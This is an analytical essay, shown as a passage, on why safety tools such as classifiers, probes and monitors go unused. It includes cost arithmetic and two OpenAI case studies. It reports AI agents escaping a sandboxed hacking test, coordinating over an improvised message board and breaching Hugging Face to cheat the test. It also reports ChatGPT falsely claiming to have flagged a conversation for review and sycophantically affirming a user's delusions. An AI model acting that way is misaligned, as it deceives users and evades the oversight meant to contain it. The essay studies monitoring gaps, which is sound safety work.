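# Why organizations fail to deploy safety tools they have already built

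## What it means for a safety tool to exist but not run

A safety tool is software or a procedure that detects, blocks or reduces a specific harm. Companies that develop AI systems build many of them, including classifiers that sort messages or conversations into categories such as harmless and harmful, monitors that watch what a system does and raise an alarm, and watermarks that identify text or images as machine-made. Hospitals, social media platforms and software firms have their own, such as bedside alarms and filters for abusive posts. Some of these tools never run where the harm happens, while others run but nobody acts on the results.

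The deployment gap is the difference between the safety tools an organization has working and those that run where harm can occur and whose output a person or another system acts on. A classifier that scores every chatbot message and writes the scores to a file no one opens is technically running, but it protects nobody, so it is part of the gap. Some gaps are justified, because a tool that works badly should stay in the laboratory.

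### From prototype to follow-up

Suppose a company with a popular chatbot wants to find users in distress. A small research team gathers several thousand old conversations, asks clinicians to label those where the user seems at risk, and trains a classifier on the labels. The classifier gives each new conversation a score between 0 and 1. Many tools stop at this stage, as research prototypes, for ordinary reasons. The team publishes a paper, moves on to its next project, and leaves behind code that only its members know how to run.

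If the work continues, the team tests the classifier on stored, labeled conversations that were not used to train it. This test takes little effort and puts no user at risk, but its results can mislead because future conversations may differ from the stored ones. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for an obstruction. On stored images, it scored 0.90 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick cases above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 523 kidneys from new patients, it scored 0.50 and marked every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger on average, but most of the drop occurred because the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs,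 the score rose to 0.85.

This harmed no child, because the clinicians could not see the predictions. The model ran on real patients in real time while their care went on as before. Medical researchers call this a silent trial, and software engineers call it a shadow deployment. The equivalent for the distress classifier is to score live conversations without changing anything for the users. The paper on *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, gives a more basic reason for a silent trial, which is to check whether live data reach the model properly.

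Silent runs catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) with a rule that treated repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first silent day, the rule fired on a star-rating field that legitimately appeared in about ten sources. In live use, the same false alarm would have come back every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. That is good evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show how the monitor would handle a real fabrication in live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger silent run at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a classifier for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons flagged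 0.05% of live traffic over a month.

A tool can also stall at this stage because the silent run shows that it costs too much or flags too many people, or because the company never sets a date to end the run.

If the company sends the distress classifier's flags to staff, it has to hire and train reviewers and write a rule for what counts as urgent. The tool stalls if flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them, or if reviewers lack the authority to act. An organization can also receive a warning and not act on it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

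The next stage is automatic action, in which the system responds to a flag without waiting for a person. It might show a helpline number, end the conversation or hand it to a more careful model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some chats with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons longer before answering.

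Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam in April 2025, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored his messages throughout, and that the company could stop conversations or flag them for human review. It also alleges that OpenAI already refused requests for copyrighted text but "chose not to deploy" these abilities for self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If the parents are right, the detector was running in production, the live system that serves real users, but its scores did not trigger any action.

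The last stage is follow-up, when a person or system outside the conversation takes over. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one version, in which an adult user names a friend or relative in advance. When the automated system flags a serious concern about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message without a transcript. The feature covers only users who chose to set it up.

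A safety tool can detect a threat and still fall short if the rules for reporting it are inadequate. In June 2025, OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen of them debated whether to tell the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company banned the account but did not contact the police because it judged that the case did not meet its standard of an imminent threat. In February 2026, the account's owner allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, OpenAI said it had since changed its policies and would have referred the same content to the police under the new ones, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*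 (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026).

Tools do not always go through these stages in order. A filter for weapons questions may go straight from a silent run to automatic blocking, with no staff alerts in between. The same tool may also be at different stages in different places. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, states that guardrails OpenAI already used in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. So there is seldom a yes-or-no answer to whether a company has deployed a tool. It depends on which products the tool runs on, what share of the traffic it covers, how sensitive its setting is, and who does what when it fires.

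### How to measure a tool, in a thousand conversations

Most arguments about deployment rely on a few measurements. Suppose the distress classifier processes 1,000 conversations, and the users in 20 of them really are in distress.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in distress | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| User not in distress | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All conversations | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

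The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, meaning the kind the tool is meant to detect. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags are therefore wrong in this example, but people often confuse the false-positive rate with precision and take 5% to mean that only one flag in twenty is wrong.

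All of these numbers except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. Suppose the company raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 20 conversations, 10 of them correctly. Precision doubles to 50% and the false-positive rate drops to about 1%, but recall falls to 50%, so the classifier now misses ten people in distress instead of four. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

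The Raine case shows how much a confidence threshold can affect what a reviewer sees. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. A reviewer who saw only those above 90% would have seen about one-sixteenth of the flagged messages. The last image he uploaded scored 0%, so changing the threshold would not have caught it.

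Existing tools vary widely in how they balance catching attacks against flagging harmless prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares classifiers for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. In the paper's tests, one classifier caught 95.2% of attacks but also flagged 64.5% of harmless prompts, while another flagged far fewer prompts but missed 39% of attacks.

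The actual base rate can be much lower than 2%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The same classifier is less precise when the harm is rarer, because there are more harmless cases it could flag by mistake for each harmful one.

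### Checking before the response or after it

Besides making errors, a safety tool can add latency, which is the delay before the user gets a response, and compute overhead, which is the extra computation it needs as a percentage of what the main model uses. Cunningham and colleagues write that a 23% compute overhead and the refusal rate limited how practical an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier was to deploy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that OpenAI spent up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some recent launches. Because that figure is a share of total compute, 16% would be an overhead of about 19% if all the remaining compute went to the main model.

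How much latency matters depends on when the tool runs. A company can check a response before sending it, which can prevent the harm but makes the user wait. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for outside developers, describes a selective form of this, in which OpenAI can hold back a response to a user who may be breaking its rules while it runs further checks. If the response fails them, the user sees none of it. Anthropic's system checks the response while the model is still writing it and cuts off the rest if it flags a problem.

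Making a safety checker faster can make it less accurate. *HazardAuditor* (2026) presents a checker for agents that operate computers. The checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and takes 3.14 seconds on average. A stripped-down version took about 0.3 seconds but correctly passed only 41% of safe cases, compared with 88% for the full version. The paper recommends the fast version only for a first screening.

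The alternative is to review conversations afterwards. Users do not have to wait for the check, so the company can use a slower and more careful tool. OpenAI runs its own reasoning classifier this way in some circumstances. The drawback is that the user has already received the response, so a review may come too late if the response contained instructions for making a weapon. But a review the same evening could still do a great deal of good for a user whose distress builds over weeks. It can also cover the whole conversation, which helps because signs of risk can be subtle and scattered over many messages, as OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026. A company that finds real-time checks too slow for its chatbot therefore still has to explain why it does not review conversations afterwards.

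### Six explanations and who holds them

Why do working tools stall? The main answers come from people who have watched the problem from different places:

- Engineers who run live systems tend to point to cost and delay, since a tool that slows every response and adds to the computing bill has to compete with everything else the company could do with the money.
- Engineers who build classifiers more often blame false alarms, which can make a tool a nuisance to thousands of people for each one it helps.
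- Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, find that staff stop responding to warnings after many that proved unimportant, a tendency known as alert fatigue.
- Organizational scholars look for a missing owner: one team builds the tool, another runs the product, and switching the tool on is nobody's job.
- Former staff and plaintiffs tend to say that the company put growth and revenue first.
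- Accident theorists, who study how disasters develop, describe a gradual erosion in which daily pressure wears down safeguards through small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time.

The stage at which a tool stalled suggests why it stalled, but doesn't settle every case. Cost should stop a tool before or during the silent run, and alert fatigue can only set in once there are alerts. But "too expensive" depends partly on what a company is willing to pay, so an engineer and a plaintiff can look at the same decision and each find their own explanation confirmed.

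### What outsiders can see

Most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of sources. Developers publish research papers, as well as system cards that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Courts make complaints and replies public. After a serious failure, a company may release an incident report. Sometimes employees talk to journalists, which is how the Tumbler Ridge debate came to light. Occasionally, outsiders can run a published tool themselves. For example, a former OpenAI researcher applied classifiers that the company had helped develop to the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe in an imaginary mathematical breakthrough.

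Papers and lawsuits each favor certain kinds of cases. A paper usually appears when something works. For instance, the statement that cost and refusals had held back Anthropic's earlier classifier comes from the paper that announced its cheaper replacement. If the replacement had failed, that statement might never have been published. Lawsuits favor failures, because they follow a death or an injury and the plaintiffs choose which records to quote. Nobody has a reason to write about a tool that a company deployed without difficulty and that has worked ever since, or about one that a company dropped before outsiders had heard of it.

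Published research offers little evidence about how safety tools are used after deployment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities, and found that the companies' research increasingly focuses on the period before deployment. It recommends giving outside researchers more access to data from deployed systems. Medicine has a longer tradition of publishing trials, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their AI models in routine use.

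Nobody can say what fraction of working safety tools go unused, or whether AI companies leave a larger share unused than hospitals do. The known cases can show how a tool ends up unused, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most became known when an organization announced a success or could not hide a serious harm.

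## Two OpenAI cases: the Allan Brooks chats and the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI cases are publicly documented in enough detail to test these explanations. In 2025, Allan Brooks spent about three weeks in a delusional conversation with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had built classifiers for some of the warning signs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, two weeks after staff investigated an alarm about agents in the same kind of test and let the test continue.

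### Classifiers built to study emotional use

The classifiers come from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which describes a first set of 25 that OpenAI's researchers built. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure after reading part of a conversation. One question is whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name, and another is whether the user would rather discuss feelings with the chatbot than with people.

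Five of the 25 classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 check for narrower signs, and they run only if a related broad classifier has detected its theme. This saves computation because many conversations have little emotional content.

OpenAI ran this set of classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, which took about 36 million classifications. Nobody read the conversations, and the system kept only the labels. It linked the labels to user accounts, so the researchers could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature over time. Most of these users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A tool for finding users in trouble has to pick out a small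 group in this way. The labels also fitted what users reported about themselves, since people who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often.

The researchers then built a second set of 53 classifiers. It was larger and had no broad first step to filter out unemotional chats, so they ran it only on conversations from a trial OpenAI conducted with the MIT Media Lab. The trial's 981 participants used ChatGPT for 28 days and produced 31,857 conversations. OpenAI published the questions for both sets, so anyone with access to a language model can use them.

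The study showed that OpenAI could score real conversations in bulk and link the scores to accounts. But the researchers designed the classifiers to produce statistics. They checked the first set against a small number of internal examples, and they warn that the results describe general patterns better than individual conversations. The privacy rules that let OpenAI analyze sensitive chats also meant nobody would contact a user whose chats looked alarming. To turn the classifiers into a safety tool, OpenAI would have needed more testing, a different privacy policy and someone to receive the flags.

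### What Adler found in Brooks's chats

Brooks, a small-business owner, had no history of mental illness. His conversation with ChatGPT lasted about 300 hours and more than a million words. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), he came to believe that the fate of the world depended on what he did with his supposed mathematical discovery. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him stop believing this.

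When Brooks realized what had happened, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had no such ability. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times and described the psychological harm. The replies were mostly generic. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that one gave advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. Support staff did not pass his warnings to the company's trust and safety team.

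Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran the published classifiers on them. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools could have seen the signs. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

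OpenAI replied that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. OpenAI did not mention the classifiers in the statement Nolan quotes.

It is not public whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time. They may have gone unused since the study, or they may have been producing scores that went only into internal statistics. Brooks would have been equally unprotected either way, but the reasons would differ. Cost might explain why a company never runs a classifier, but it is a poor explanation for ignoring scores the company has already paid for.

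Adler's percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats. Neither of his two labels appears in the first set, so they probably come from the second, which OpenAI ran only on the trial conversations. The study doesn't give their rates across ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Chatbots often have good reason to agree with people, since someone who asks for a soup recipe, for example, says nothing to dispute. Brooks's 85% would barely stand out if the classifier found unwavering agreement in 70% of messages in such chats, but it would be very unusual if the rate were 5%.

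Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake, because in the trial Phang and colleagues counted a whole conversation as positive if the classifier fired on any part of it. Suppose a classifier wrongly fires on 1% of harmless messages, and that these errors are independent. A harmless conversation with 10 messages then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 200 messages has an 87% chance. At that error rate, an alarm using this rule would go off for most people who have very long conversations with ChatGPT.

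The study proposes correcting for conversation length by calculating the probability that a fixed number of messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would include at least one flagged message. If the classifier flags 2 of 200 messages and 10 are drawn, the conversation's score drops from 1 to about 0.1. If it flags 170 of 200, the 85% that Adler found, the score stays almost exactly 1. The length of Brooks's conversation therefore can't explain Adler's result. Adler also reported the share of messages flagged, which does not rise just because a conversation is long.

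Adler has shown that the classifiers heavily flag a conversation already known to be harmful, but not yet that they could have picked it out from millions of others without flagging a great many harmless ones. OpenAI could settle this by running the same classifiers on a random sample of long, ordinary conversations.

Delay is a weak explanation here, because the conversation went on for weeks and OpenAI could have reviewed it overnight.

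### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although its GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

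OpenAI's commercial products have classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks. The company turned them off for this test because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability, according to its first public statement, on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). That is a good reason, because a developer needs to know what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. A classifier that blocked the first hacking attempt would end the test before the developer learned this.

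But that reason applies only to blocking. A classifier can also score what agents do without interfering, as in a silent trial, and send the worst cases to staff. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, though, so the production classifiers that OpenAI says would have caught the break-in would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed inside the test. If the classifiers flag nearly every run, staff can't tell from the flags which agents have escaped.

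Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex, is closer to what the test needed. A second model checks actions that require extra permissions, and either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The standing instructions given to the model may also have mattered. In preliminary experiments that ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold.

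Another of OpenAI's safety tools was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and looks for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI had long used this monitoring on its internal coding agents and long-running sessions, but it acknowledges that these efforts focused on internal coding and not on research workloads, which include training and tests.

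By starting with coding agents, OpenAI left monitoring weakest in its hacking tests, where it had turned off other safeguards and was running experimental models at full strength. That order was defensible, because coding agents work on software that a company uses, while the hacking tests were supposed to be sealed off. But in May 2026, two months before the breach, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found gaps in internal monitoring.

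### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's account includes three occasions on which staff saw signs of trouble before agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board | About six weeks |
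| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 days |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7 | 6 days |

The June 27 alert is the clearest case of a tool that worked without changing the outcome. It fired, someone investigated, and their team correctly identified the source. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps the staff considered a hacking alarm normal during a hacking test. They may also have felt that identifying the source settled the matter, even though the source was the problem.

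Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests that OpenAI started after the July repairs. But a decision to stop might have led someone to ask why isolated agents were exchanging messages. The staff who handled the June alert and the team that had noticed the message board in May knew about it, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not. They treated the incident as a break-in to one service, repaired that service, and allowed the tests to restart.

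The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that evaluations continued in each case. This slightly understates the July response, which included repairs and a short pause. But it is accurate about the result, since the tests resumed and agents regained internet access the next day.

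Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* cites an admission in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios also reports that, in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

After the breach, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI says that if its current system had been running then, it would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

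This claim is about a past event, and OpenAI expanded the system after that event. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that, for its review of past runs, the company used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behavior involved. Those improvements were sensible, but if the monitor now in use includes them, its success on this incident is weak evidence about the next one, because OpenAI used this incident to adjust it. A stronger test would use runs that the developers had not studied, including some in which agents misbehaved in unfamiliar ways.

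OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that paged the security team about every test would have paged it before the breach too. The company's review after the incident covered millions of runs, which gives some idea of how many a monitor would have to check. For every million harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alerts, and a rate of 1% would produce 10,000. Only the most severe alerts lead to a page, so staff would get fewer pages than that. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the new monitor would have produced one urgent page that week or several hundred.

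Even if the claim is right, the page would have come after other warnings OpenAI already had, including the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach. A page based on the agents' own reasoning might have been much harder to dismiss because it could have shown staff what the agents were trying to do, but someone would still have had to stop the test.

For that reason, the new rules about responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would require them to rule out a real problem first.

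This makes the missing false-alarm rate more important, because each false alarm that staff can't resolve in half an hour now interrupts research. If that happens often, researchers will have a reason to ask for a higher threshold or exemptions.

OpenAI also plans to specify which behavior requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test or isolate a system. It is building tools to halt tests across the company and infrastructure to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Several of these measures were still in development when OpenAI published the report in August 2026. In July, the company had said that its immediate restrictions slowed research, which suggests that at least some of these protections would have slowed it before the breach as well.

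No outside reviewer has publicly confirmed that the new monitoring would have given the earlier warning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside its scope. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

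### Four different failures

OpenAI's safety tools failed to help in these two cases for different reasons, and each case would have needed a different remedy, though people can describe both as OpenAI failing to use its own tools.

| What went wrong | Safety tool | What might have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As far as outsiders know, OpenAI never connected the tool to any response | Emotional-use classifiers | Tests on ordinary chats, and a team to act on the flags |
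| OpenAI switched the tool off for a reason | Classifiers that block hacking | An alarm that does not block, and that can tell assigned hacking from an escape |
| OpenAI pointed the tool at other work | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Coverage of training and tests |
| Staff received an alert and set it aside | Network security monitoring | A rule to pause until staff can rule out danger |

The existing detector had already found the activity behind the June 27 alert, so a better detector would have done little. A stricter rule for responding to alerts would not have helped Brooks unless one of the classifiers was sending alerts to somebody. OpenAI could defend turning off its blocking classifiers, but that defense does not explain why it had so little other monitoring in the same place.

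Some of the six explanations also fit these failures better than others. Cost may well have kept the larger set of emotional-use classifiers off ordinary traffic, since the researchers gave the set's size as one reason for running it only on the trial. But cost can't explain why staff set aside an alert they had already investigated. Alert fatigue could explain that decision, but OpenAI has not published how many alarms the on-call staff were handling in June or how many had turned out to be harmless. A missing owner fits the message board case particularly well, because two groups of employees knew about the board and the people leading the July response did not.

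## The view that cost and delay keep tools out of production

Engineers who run live systems tend to judge a safety tool like any other feature, by whether it is worth its cost. A popular chatbot answers so many messages that a fraction of a cent on each becomes a large bill. On this view, a company that leaves a working tool switched off may have correctly judged that the tool isn't worth the expense.

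The sums fit into one inequality. The company should run the tool if:

expected harm prevented > compute cost + cost of delay + cost of false alarms

The left side multiplies the number of harmful cases by the tool's recall, the chance that acting on a flag prevents the harm, and the severity of the harm. The right side includes the value of the users who give up because replies are slower, as well as the staff time that false alarms waste and the annoyance they cause.

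### The inequality with numbers in it

One example is a tool that looks for users who may be losing touch with reality. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The other numbers in this example are made-up round numbers.

| Cost | Assumption | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The main model costs $10,000 to run, and the tool adds 20% | $2,000 |
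| Delay | Slower replies lose the company a tenth of a cent per message | $1,000 |
| False alarms | The tool flags 0.1% of harmless messages, about 1,000, at $2 each | $2,000 |
| Total | | $5,000 |

With a recall of 80%, the tool finds 80 of the 100 messages. If the company values a life at $10 million, the tool pays for itself when acting on correct flags saves one life per 160,000 flags, because 80 × $10 million ÷ 160,000 is $5,000.

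A supporter of the tool might guess that the true figure is one in 10,000, which would make the benefit $80,000, or 16 times the cost. A skeptic might guess one in a million, since most people who show these signs are in no immediate danger and the chatbot may already respond well to many of those who are. That would make the benefit $800, less than a sixth of the cost. Both guesses are reasonable, and a company would struggle to find out which is right. To measure an effect this small, it would have to follow millions of flagged users and withhold help from some of them.

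Computing expenses and the effect of delay are much easier to estimate than harm. A company sees its computing bill every month, and it can measure the effect of delay in a few weeks by slowing replies for some users and checking whether they come back. When one side of the inequality is known fairly well and the other could be wrong by a factor of 100, whoever chooses the harm estimate largely determines the result.

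### Why a second model costs so much

The obvious way to check a chatbot is to have another language model read everything the chatbot reads and writes. For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number set during training). A checker a quarter the size of the main model, reading the same text, therefore adds about a quarter to the computing bill.

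Published figures are consistent with this. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts the added cost at about 25% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku screens traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), reports that the cost could double if the checker is as capable as the model it checks.

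A second model can also add delay. If it is small enough, it can check the user's prompt while the main model is starting work, without holding up the reply. Checking the reply without adding delay is harder, because the second model can't read a passage until the main model has written it.

### A cheap first look and a costly second one

A probe avoids most of this expense by reusing activations, the numbers that the main model already computes at each of its layers as it processes each token. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation looks. Developers find the weights by training the probe on conversations labeled harmful or harmless. After that, the only extra work is computing the weighted sum.

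Cunningham and colleagues work out an example with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate checker needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

A probe can be less accurate than a full model, so developers often use it as the first of two stages. The probe scores everything and passes on anything suspicious, and a more expensive classifier then judges only those cases. The total cost is:

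cost of the first stage + share passed on × cost of the second stage

Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model, the second classifier would add 25% if it checked all traffic, and the probe flags 5% of traffic for that second check. Together they add 0.1% plus 5% of 25%, or 1.35%. The probe can also be set to flag more readily, because a false alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Its misses matter more, since the second classifier never checks traffic that the probe doesn't flag.

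The extra delay falls only on the few conversations that go to the second stage.

### Anthropic's bill, and what each figure is a percentage of

Anthropic has published costs for several generations of its weapons classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers. The prototype withstood months of attempts to break it, but it cost too much to run and refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement also describes an improved version, which needed 23.7% more compute than the same Claude model without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was small enough to be chance.

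The system from January 2026 adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The 1% is calculated as if the classifiers guarded Claude Opus 4.0. The trial on live traffic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, to which the same classifiers would probably add a larger percentage.

The technical paper by Cunningham and colleagues compares four designs on one scale, which shows where the savings came from.

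| Design | Compute (older design = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Moving from the single large classifier to the first two-stage design cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer and better-engineered classifier accounted for a factor of three, so splitting the work contributed less than a factor of two. The small model at the front, a third of the size of the second classifier, read all the traffic and made up 77% of the two-stage design's cost. The probe reduced that part to almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which brought the total down to roughly one-eighth of what it had been.

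The advance was mainly in compute, which fell by more than 96%. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the older design in the paper's own comparison to 0.05%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured from 0.38%, a noisy estimate from a small sample.

### Other developers' figures

Google DeepMind got similar savings on another task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe classifies the clear cases as harmful or harmless and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination could make fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. The work informed Google's decisions about the probes it now runs on public versions of Gemini.

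In the earlier Anthropic study of cheap monitors, researchers also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier and reusing the earlier layers. This did slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25% to costs. The researchers put the cost of the retrained layer at about 4% and that of a probe at 0.1%, but both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

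The most recent figure comes from the AI developer Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) added a probe to the company's Beam model. With 64 people using the system at once, the amount of text it could produce fell by 0.6%. That figure excludes the cost of the additional processor that ran the probe. The probe also caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions.

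These percentages exclude the cost of building the probe. Reflection AI trained its probe on more than a million labeled passages, and engineers had to fit it into the software that serves the model. A probe also reads the activations of one particular model, so a developer has to retrain it for each new model. Companies that rent a model from another developer usually can't see its activations. For them, a second model may be the only checker they can run, and the cost argument remains about as strong as it was in 2025.

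OpenAI has used up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some launches, which shows how much a developer will commit when it takes a harm seriously. This high starting level is deliberate. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often begins with strict rules and a lot of checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns the real risks. Smaller, faster classifiers pick out the content that needs the more compute-intensive review. A company that accepts 16% for one risk can't easily argue that 1% is too much for another, unless it thinks the second risk is much smaller.

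### The ChatGPT router

The best-documented case of delay working against a safeguard is the ChatGPT router, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each question to either a fast model, Instant, or a slower reasoning model, Thinking, which could take minutes to answer.

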